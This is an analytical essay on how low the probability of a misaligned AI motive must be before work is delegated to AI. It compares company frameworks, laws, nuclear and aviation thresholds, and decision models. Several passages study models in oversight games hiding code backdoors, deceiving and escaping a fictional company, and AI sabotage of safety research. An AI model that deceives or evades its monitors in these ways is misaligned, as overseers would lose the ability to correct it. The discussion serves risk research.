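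Once a model passed a certain capability threshold, Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous models, would have required the company to show that it had reduced misalignment risks to "acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that standard, introduced the regular risk reports, and separated what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises people had relied on and that the new policy was designed above all to be flexible.

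Anthropic now assesses two quantities for each danger. The added risk is what its own systems contribute beyond the risk from other developers' systems. The industry-wide risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and took similar precautions.

The case for considering added risk is that a company controls only its own actions. If Anthropic stopped, its customers would mostly go to competitors, and if those competitors were less careful, the total risk could rise. A limit on absolute risk might then force the most careful developer to withdraw and leave the world worse off. Weighing costs and benefits also resembles how the FDA decides on drugs, which involves no fixed limit or formula. A company that admits it can't calculate the risk also avoids the false precision of RobotCorp's 1 in 40,000.

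But counting only the risk each company adds can make a dangerous industry look harmless. Suppose five similar companies together create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If any one of them quit, the other four would take over most of its work, and the chance would fall only to 9.9 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that it adds 0.1 percentage points. Those contributions total 0.5 points, so 9.5 points are attributed to no company.

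Anthropic is right to report the industry-wide risk as well as its own added risk, but the two figures can support opposite decisions. In the example, each company's added risk might pass a cost-benefit test while the industry's total failed it badly. If all five companies decided by their own added risk, all five would carry on. Only an agreement or a law that bound all of them could make them act on the industry's total.

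The benefits are also hard to check. Anthropic's good influence on other developers may be real, but the company itself judges how large that influence is, and it profits from a favourable answer. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's claims about a drug's benefits, but no agency reviews an AI developer's claims in this way. Even an honest judge would need some idea of the odds to compare with the break-even probability, and "very low" could be above or below it.

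### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safeguards on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

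OpenAI gives examples of arguments that could justify going ahead despite the risk of misalignment: the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by itself, it reliably follows instructions or human values, or the people and systems overseeing it would catch any misbehaviour. These correspond roughly to the steps from motive to harm. Deliberate underperformance and undermining of safeguards are only "research categories" in this version, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

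The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses misalignment more directly but calls its approach exploratory. It has two levels. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without extra safeguards DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At this level, DeepMind suggests having an automated system monitor the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when DeepMind can't rule out the danger even with that monitoring, and DeepMind was still researching what to do in that case. In the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that outside reviewers criticised, DeepMind tried to show that the model lacked these abilities.

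A standard of "can't rule out" requires the developer to show that a danger is absent. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Someone still has to decide how improbable a danger must be before it counts as ruled out.

The three companies differ most in what would make them act. OpenAI and DeepMind tie safeguards to specific abilities, so an outsider with access to the model could test whether the safeguards were required. Anthropic rates overall risk, including motives and monitoring, which is more relevant to delegation but harder for an outsider to contest. None of the three has said what probability of a misaligned motive would be too high.

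### What governments require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including all three of these, made voluntary commitments to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. They also promised to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. A footnote lets companies define the thresholds by estimates of risk, but also by a model's abilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, so a company could keep these commitments without stating a probability.

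The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, compare the result with criteria that they have set and justified in advance, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

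The code still lets a company express its risk estimate as a probability distribution, a score, a position on a grid or a description in words. The company's criteria for accepting risk must normally include tiers based on a model's abilities, but tiers based on estimated risk are optional. A European regulator can therefore ask a company why it considers a risk acceptable, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, but the regulator has no figure of its own to compare with the answer.

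California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for dangerous abilities and how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk from models they use internally, including the risk that those models get around oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

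The law gives numbers for severity. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as a model evading its developer's control. For likelihood, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A 1 in 10 chance of such an incident would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether a 1 in 10,000 chance would. Anthropic says its risk reports use "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence, and not as the state defines it. It deals with the legal definition in separate documents.

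Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A waiting period is easy to enforce and would give evaluators time to look for a misaligned motive. But none of these measures limits the acceptable probability of such a motive, and a government would still have to decide how much risk justified blocking training.

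AI developers and regulators have good reasons for not stating a number. A legal limit on the chance of a misaligned motive, which nobody can measure, would mostly reward companies for producing favourable estimates. Similar doubts kept American nuclear regulators from using their safety goals in licensing, but they still published the goals, so anyone could see what they were aiming for. Academics and campaigners have proposed comparable figures for AI, but no government has adopted one.

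### What readers make of "very low"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed on the wording, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Words for small probabilities mislead readers even more. In a 2004 study, Peter Knapp and colleagues told heart patients about side effects of a cholesterol drug, either in words or in numbers. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect put their chance of getting it at 18 per cent on average. Those who read the true figure, 0.04 per cent, also overestimated their chance, but by much less, putting it at 2.1 per cent.

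Practice and translation don't remove the problem. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested people in 24 countries on sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which officially define terms such as "very unlikely". Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied widely. Other experiments have found that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or the outcome is severe. A reader who fears AI and one who doesn't may therefore take the same rating to mean different probabilities.

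Official scales disagree with one another too, since each suits the events that its users deal with:

| Scale | Phrase | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| UN climate panel | Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| European medicine leaflets | Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

Anthropic says that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". On the climate panel's scale, that phrase covers probabilities up to 10 per cent, which is 855 times the limit of 1 in 8,550 for a company that lets an AI direct its work. If Anthropic meant something like the "very rare" of a medicine leaflet, the probability would be within the limit. Someone deciding whether to delegate safety research to Mythos 5 would reach opposite conclusions under the two readings.

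The people who write and review the ratings don't always distinguish "low" from "very low". Anthropic's February report rated three of its four dangers "very low" and then summed up all four as "low". Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says alignment risk "remains" low, although the April rating was "very low" and Anthropic did not officially raise it until August. METR's review of the 2025 pilot agreed in its summary that the risk was "low", and later that the risk from internal use was "very low". None of this is a problem if "low" includes "very low", but then the August change, which many readers took as the report's main news, is hard to interpret.

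Verbal ratings still carry some information. When a company uses the same vocabulary in successive reports, a change in wording probably shows whether the risk is rising or falling, and April's "higher than for previous models" makes the direction explicit. Words are also better than a figure that nobody can defend. Developers could keep the words and add a range, such as "very low, by which we mean between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000". Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted the climate panel's words more accurately when the numerical ranges appeared with them. If Anthropic had attached ranges in April and August, readers would know whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

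## AI thresholds justified by comparison with other hazards

Anyone who replaces a phrase like "very low" with a number has to justify the number. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways that regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and other industries chose their risk thresholds. Some regulators start from risks that people already accept, as Britain's did when it compared nuclear accidents with traffic accidents. Most seem to have copied figures from another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Two well-known figures for AI, one from Stuart Russell and one from a group at MIT that includes the physicist Max Tegmark, are based on comparisons with nuclear hazards.

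Regulators' limits on the risk to one person are fairly consistent, with many allowing about a 1 in a million chance of death a year. Limits for disasters vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable. A misaligned AI that directs important work is a disaster risk, so a developer who copies a limit from another hazard could choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

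### Why a limit should inform a decision but not settle it

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to treat a risk threshold as one consideration among several, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates.

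They still want companies to set limits in advance, because this makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A common unit also shows whether a company is spending heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one.

An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, who could then veto the decision, or to pay for deeper tests by outsiders. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. When the risk comes from a misaligned motive, this gives the company more leeway than a duty to notify someone with a veto, because it will almost always have good reason to distrust the estimate.

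Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and having a different assessor estimate each one, so that no single assessor could easily manipulate the combined estimate to fall below the limit.

Experts are divided about strict limits. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

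| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on those of other industries | 0.61 |
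| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Companies should follow a strict rule, such as no deployment above the threshold | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |

Respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues leaned towards borrowing limits from other industries, but they agreed more strongly that those limits might not suit AI. The two views are compatible if a borrowed limit is treated as a first guess. Respondents also liked the idea of three risk bands, as in British nuclear regulation, where risks in the middle band must be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The survey covered how to set thresholds, not what the figures should be. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate at all, which may have made thresholds seem more desirable.

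At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop for AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the workshop opens its discussion of those industries with the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that advanced AI is new, keeps changing and has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it could do harm. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators first discussed thresholds.

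That reply is partly right. The NRC adopted its safety goals only 11 years after the first full study of reactor risk. But nuclear analysts could build their estimates from the failure rates of ordinary parts. The chance of a misaligned motive can't be estimated that way, because a motive has no such parts.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Deepika Raman, were more willing to accept rough thresholds. Their 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk cover eight kinds of danger, including deception and AI autonomy, and advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. The advice makes sense for a threshold based on ability, because testers can tell roughly how far a model is from it. It is less useful for a limit on the chance of a misaligned motive, because reasonable estimates of that chance differ by a factor of hundreds.

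### Russell's limit for extinction

Russell has long argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a US Senate forum, made that demand but did not give a numerical threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a report that grades AI companies on safety, includes a comment by Russell. He asked the companies for proof that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". According to Euronews (2025), analysts who studied the report found that no company had a testable plan for keeping highly capable AI under human control.

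Russell explained his reasoning to Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. If people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he said, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a version of this argument that puts the acceptable risk at 1 in a million a year for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction.

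Neither starting point matches the American target for meltdowns, which the NRC sets at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage. That is a thousand times looser than the figure Russell gave Whitworth. If the world's roughly 400 operating reactors melted down at exactly that rate, there would be a meltdown about every 25 years. Koch's 1 in a million matches the NRC's troublesome target for large releases of radioactive material. Britain has an objective of 1 in 10 million a year, but it applies to accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people.

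The closest match for 1 in 100 million in the history of American safety goals is a design target that Chauncey Starr proposed and the NRC never adopted. Manufacturers calculate meltdown rates of around 1 in 10 million a year or lower for some recent reactor designs, so Russell may have had those in mind. But these rates are predictions rather than requirements, and the record of earlier predictions is a reason to be wary of them.

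The step from meltdown to extinction is even less secure. Russell makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter, but extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. A group of UN agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident so far, might eventually kill up to 4,000 people. The death of all 8 billion people would be 2 million times as many, even without counting future generations. Other ways of getting from nuclear limits to extinction give very different answers:

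| Starting point | How the limit changes for extinction | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's meltdown figure, 1 in 10 million | 10 to 100 times stricter | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| American core-damage target, 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 times stricter | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| American core-damage target, 1 in 10,000 | Stricter in proportion to deaths | 1 in 20 billion |
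| British "broadly acceptable" risk to one person | Unchanged, since extinction kills each person once | 1 in a million |
| Dutch rule for large accidents | Stricter with the square of the number of deaths | 1 in 60 billion trillion |

Russell's limit is 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the British figure for one person, but much looser than a limit based on the number of deaths. Each row is a comparison with nuclear power, and none except perhaps the last is obviously unreasonable.

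Koch's version also compares the limit to the risk from an asteroid, which is a better argument for 1 in 100 million. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years. A rule that AI should add no more to the risk of extinction than asteroids do needs no assumption about reactors. But people didn't choose the asteroid risk, so living with it isn't evidence that they would accept a second risk of the same size.

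Russell told Whitworth that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Given his limits, that implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Whitworth also lists estimates by company leaders, from 10 per cent for Google's Sundar Pichai to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, but these are total probabilities, not yearly ones. Spread evenly over a century, 10 per cent is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which fits Russell's claim. If most of the danger falls within the next decade, the yearly risk in that decade is about 1 in 100, ten times what his claim implies.

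A developer would struggle to show that it had met his limit. Suppose the AI that directs a company's work serves for two years, with the same probabilities as before, and any successful act means a permanent loss of control. A yearly limit of 1 in 100 million then requires the chance of a misaligned motive to be below about 1 in 43 million. Someone with a 25 per cent prior for such a motive would need a safety case with less than a 1 in 11 million chance of being flawed.

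Russell probably wouldn't see this as an objection. He compares superintelligent AI to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and that never lands, and says people shouldn't board until they are absolutely sure it is safe. He also signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which he thinks they could do with different methods. His figure is therefore best read as demanding a kind of proof that current methods can't supply. More recently, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he has asked governments to set a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. This is sounder than a single limit, because the acceptable probability of human extinction should be far lower than that of a stock market crash.

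### What Compton said before the first atomic test

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton reportedly agreed to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, only after a calculation showed that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

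Three versions of Compton's figure are in circulation. Engels and colleagues give 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. Some press coverage of the Compton constant gave 1 in 3 million. The original source is the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton, published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. That threshold is a tenth of the figure in the paper and nine times the one in the press.

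Other physicists from the project denied that any such probability existed. In 1976 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, responded to a magazine article that repeated Compton's figure by insisting that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable. Robert Serber, another Los Alamos physicist, recalled that Bethe had settled the question within hours when it first came up in 1942. Serber blamed Compton for keeping it under discussion. The main technical report on the question, which Edward Teller and two colleagues completed in 1946, compares how fast burning air would gain and lose energy but gives no probability of ignition.

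Bethe was right about the physics, but an informed person in 1945 could have had some doubt about the calculation. Teller and his colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect the atmosphere to burn, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their laboratory's later mistake over Castle Bravo also suggests that some doubt was reasonable. Three in a million would have been a remarkably small chance of error for such a calculation, so the figure is hard to defend even as a measure of doubt.

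Trinity is also a poor guide to how much risk society accepts. In Buck's account, the estimated risk fell just below the limit, as one would expect if someone had adjusted one number to fit the other. A three in a million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive is about 7,000 expected deaths. Only a few scientists and officials knew of the question, and their decision shows what they would accept in wartime, when they were trying to build a bomb before Germany did.

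### The oversight experiments

Tegmark has publicly put the Compton constant above 90 per cent. The main text of the paper contains no such estimate, but some of its experiments produced failure rates of about that size. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated each model's skill in both roles with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

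p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They then fitted a line relating skill at each game to a model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. From those lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability:

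| Game | Houdini's aim | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Avoid discovery by five other players while secretly eliminating them | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that the Guard inspects | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

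Engels and colleagues instructed every Houdini to try to win, so these failure rates estimate only the chance that nobody stops a harmful act. The Compton constant, the chance of losing control, also depends on whether the AI has a misaligned motive and acts on it. Suppose an AI with such a motive acts on it with probability 0.9, and oversight fails 90.6 per cent of the time. If the chance of the motive is 25 per cent, Carlsmith's estimate for scheming, the chance of losing control is about 20 per cent. With Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 per cent, it is about 1 in 1,200. A Compton constant above 90 per cent would require near certainty that the AI will have such a motive and act on it, and the experiments provide no evidence for either.

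They are also weak evidence about the last link. In Wargames, a third model narrated five imaginary months and then declared whether the AI had escaped. More capable Houdinis escaped no more often, so the 90.6 per cent may partly reflect the third model's tendency to narrate escapes. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing flaws that worked, but no better at hiding a working flaw from the Guard. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one, and that prompting a model to deceive is a crude substitute for training it to deceive. They also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models they tested, which is a large assumption for superintelligence.

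The paper's analysis of chains of oversight is more useful. In such a chain, a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, much as Bowkis and colleagues describe for alignment research, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours neither side when the players have equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game. A Guard overseeing a Houdini 400 points stronger wins 9 per cent of the time. If that gap is split into four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 36 per cent of the time and all four succeed 1.7 per cent of the time, so the chain does worse than direct oversight.

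If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points, direct oversight succeeds half the time, and two steps of 200 points raise that to 58 per cent. A chain therefore helps only if overseers start with an advantage. Developers could look for tasks that give overseers one, such as those where errors are easier to find than to hide.

### Why hourly limits transfer badly

Engels and colleagues hope to apply numerical standards from other industries to AI. They cite the NRC's core-damage target and an aviation fatality rate of 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour. That aviation rate is 10,000 times looser than the 1 in a billion that the FAA sets for a single catastrophic failure, so anyone who borrows "the aviation standard" has to specify which one they mean and decide what corresponds to a flight-hour.

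Suppose a regulator applies the stricter figure, 1 failure in a billion flight-hours, to an AI system and counts each hour that one copy runs as a flight-hour. A million copies running for a year accumulate about 8.8 billion hours. At that rate, they would produce about nine failures if failures are independent.

Copies of one AI would share a misaligned motive, as in the earlier example of the research institute. Suppose that, if the motive exists, each copy causes one failure during the year. A 1 in 114,000 chance of the motive then gives the same average number of failures:

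| | Independent failures | Shared motive |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a year | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Chance of any failure | More than 99.9% | 1 in 114,000 |
| Failures if there are any | About 9 | 1 million |

The hourly limit treats independent failures and failures from a shared motive as equal. If failures are independent, the developer would almost certainly see an early one and could correct its cause before most of the others happened. But a million copies with a shared motive could fail at once, so the first failure might come too late to act on.

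An hourly limit can also make a system look safer when more copies of it are running. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a system has a misaligned motive and causes a single catastrophe within a year. If one copy runs all year, the rate is about 1 in 880,000 per hour, more than a thousand times the limit. If a million copies run, the same risk is spread over a million times as many hours, and the rate falls to about 1 in 880 billion per hour, well within the limit. The chance of a catastrophe that year is still 1 in 100, and in reality it would probably be higher, since more copies have more opportunities to cause one.

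Flight-hours are a reasonable measure of exposure in aviation because each flight carries different passengers and faces roughly separate dangers. The risk of a misaligned motive shared by all copies of an AI is better measured for the whole system over its whole period of use, including every copy and any successors it influences. Hourly or per-task limits still suit ordinary mistakes, which vary more between copies and tasks. A developer could therefore set both kinds of limit, as long as it didn't treat a low error rate as evidence about the motive.

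Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for risk limits might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that it would leave out dangers that take longer to develop, such as a project to build a biological weapon. It would also leave out a scheming AI that waited until the second year to act. When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues recommend counting only the increase in risk. An AI that acts against its instructions is a new danger, so the limit should cover all of the risk it poses.

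### Dividing a total among successive models

A limit on total risk has to cover every model that contributes to it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from flying debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. A limit that covers fewer sources of risk has to be stricter to keep the total the same.

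A limit on total risk is divided among successive AI models in the same way. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI causes a particular catastrophe over the next ten years. If one company releases two models a year, the limit covers 20 models, and each gets 1 in 200,000. If five companies do the same, there are 100 models, and each gets 1 in a million. In that case, for an AI that directs a company's work, the chance of a misaligned motive has to be below about 1 in 855,000.

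If every new model gets the same allowance and releases never stop, the total eventually exceeds any limit. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life. If each attempt to control a new AI fails with probability p, and attempts come at intervals of τ, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance of losing control with each model | Models until the chance of having kept control is 50% | Time at two models a year |
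|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | About 3,500 years |

The formula assumes that the failures are independent, but models from one company share data, training methods and often code. If ten models each had a 1 in 100 chance of a misaligned motive, and either all or none had it, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 in 100 instead of nearly 1 in 10. Dividing the allowance equally would then be stricter than necessary, but it is still the safer rule, because the chance that at least one model has the motive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however closely the models are related.

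Nobody knows how many models there will be, so dividing the total allowed risk equally among them requires a guess. A government could instead give the first model half of the total, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so that the shares never add up to more than the total. But the tenth model would then get less than a thousandth of it, and later models will probably be more capable and do more of the delegated work. A government could also renew the allowance each year, although a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 per cent over a century.

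Retiring a model early doesn't necessarily free its share of the allowed risk for the next one. Scrapping an aircraft ends the risk of it crashing, but a retired AI's misaligned motive could persist in successors it helped to train or approve. The developer should keep counting that risk until it has checked those successors without relying on the retired model's work.

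## AI thresholds justified by costs and benefits

A limit can also come from what a particular delegation is worth. Medicine's break-even rule puts the highest acceptable chance of a loss at B/(B + L), for a gain B and a possible loss L. But a misaligned system might never cause the loss. Let h be the chance that it does, which is the product of the last two probabilities in the chain from motive to harm, and suppose that otherwise it delivers the same benefit as an aligned one. If p is the probability of the motive, delegating has an expected value of

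(1 − ph)B − phL

which is zero when

p = B / (h(B + L))

Suppose a company lets an AI tidy up old software while people review a sample of its changes. The work is worth $1 million, and sabotage would cost $19 million to find and undo. With the earlier figures for sampled review, h is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, and the break-even probability is one in three. At Carlsmith's 25 per cent, the company would gain an average of $250,000. If better review brought h below 0.05, delegation would be profitable on average even if the company knew the system was misaligned.

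Now suppose the company lets the AI direct its safety research, which is worth $10 million to the company, but successful sabotage would do permanent damage that it values at $1 trillion. With h at 0.855, the break-even probability is about 1 in 85,500, which is 28,500 times lower than in the software case. Weaker oversight lowers it by a factor of about 6, and the larger loss relative to the gain lowers it by a factor of 5,000.

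### The option to wait

Both examples compare delegating now with never delegating, but often a company could instead wait for better evidence. Suppose the loss is 999 times the benefit and a misaligned system would certainly cause it, so the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by a fifth but allows an audit that catches 90 per cent of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. The company delegates only if the audit does not flag the system. The table gives the expected value of each choice as a multiple of B, with refusing worth zero.

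| Probability of a misaligned motive | Delegate now | Wait for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −9 | −0.25 |
| 1 in 500 | −1 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

If the probability of a misaligned motive is 1 in 2,000, delegating now is better than refusing, but waiting is better than both. In this example, waiting is best when the probability is between about 1 in 130 and 1 in 3,750. A company that can wait should therefore require a probability nearly four times lower than the break-even figure before delegating immediately.

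Whether to wait for more evidence before trusting an AI depends on how good that evidence will be. Anthropic's pooled AI auditors missed 58 per cent of hidden objectives. At that miss rate, waiting is best only if the chance of a misaligned motive is between about 1 in 1,750 and 1 in 760. A company that expects no better evidence gains nothing by waiting.

Waiting may also be dangerous if competitors don't wait. Redwood Research says that deferring to AIs in a rush poses huge risks and that buying time for safety work is highly preferable. But if a developer can't buy time, Redwood thinks the best remaining strategy is probably to defer quickly to AIs that are barely capable enough for the job.

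### Delegating every decision, or only some

A developer can also hand over some kinds of decision and keep others. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, show how much difference this makes. In their model, a person (the "principal") is unsure about the world and about what the AI believes and wants. A decision problem is a set of possible acts, and the AI picks whichever act its own beliefs and values favour. The principal "values" the AI if, for every decision problem and every act a in it,

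E[u(the AI's choice)] ≥ E[u(a)]

where u measures how good the result is for the principal and the expectation uses the principal's own beliefs. In other words, the principal would never expect to do better by taking back a decision.

Even when the AI is known to share the principal's values, this requires "total trust", by an earlier theorem of Kevin Dorst and colleagues: on learning that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must come to expect it to be at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may differ, the principal must also be sure of agreeing with the AI's preferences, whatever its beliefs and values turn out to be.

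To prove this, suppose one possible version of the AI would choose b where the principal, knowing everything about that version, would choose a. We can then construct a decision in which a and b have identical results unless the AI is that version. Delegating this decision leaves the principal worse off if the AI is that version and makes no difference otherwise.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out delegating every conceivable decision to an AI if there is any chance that it has a misaligned motive. This is too strict as a practical rule because nobody faces every conceivable decision. The theorem is more relevant to an AI that runs a whole organisation, which would face an enormous range of decisions and could create new ones.

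Delegating a limited set of decisions is much easier to justify. In one example, Alice has to decide whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. She can reach three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67, and she leaves the last one shut. Bob can reach those three and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice makes an average of 0.67 per box and Bob would make 1.9 for her. She should therefore delegate to Bob even if he wants some of the money for himself, as long as he takes less than 1.23 per box.

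With the same boxes, Alice can tolerate much worse misalignment. A Bob who wanted to hurt her would open only the box that averages −1.67, which would cost her 0.33 per box. Delegating to Bob is still worthwhile if the chance that he is hostile is below 55 per cent. But if he could also open a sixth box with a certain loss of 10,000, the tolerable chance would fall to about 1 in 1,800, even though an honest Bob would never open it. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of problems an agent can get at its "reach", and in this example reach matters far more than the agent's values. They also note that a principal can learn by trial and error whom to trust with small, repeated decisions, but this works less well as the stakes rise.

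### Limiting what the AI knows

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026), economists at MIT and Northwestern, study a different safeguard. Their model has an AI that chooses which patients to treat and may be either perfectly aligned or intent on harm. Treatment is worth +1 to a patient it helps and −1 to a patient it harms. The designer fixes the share of patients the AI may treat, limits how much its data can reveal about who will benefit, and scores each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst cases.

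Suppose treatment helps 4 in 9 patients in a group, and a designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the data can identify who will benefit, the designer might let the AI treat 4/9 of the group. An aligned AI would pick all the right patients, for a payoff of 4/9, and a misaligned one would pick only patients whom treatment harms, for a payoff of −4/9. The weighted score is −1/9, so it would be better to treat nobody.

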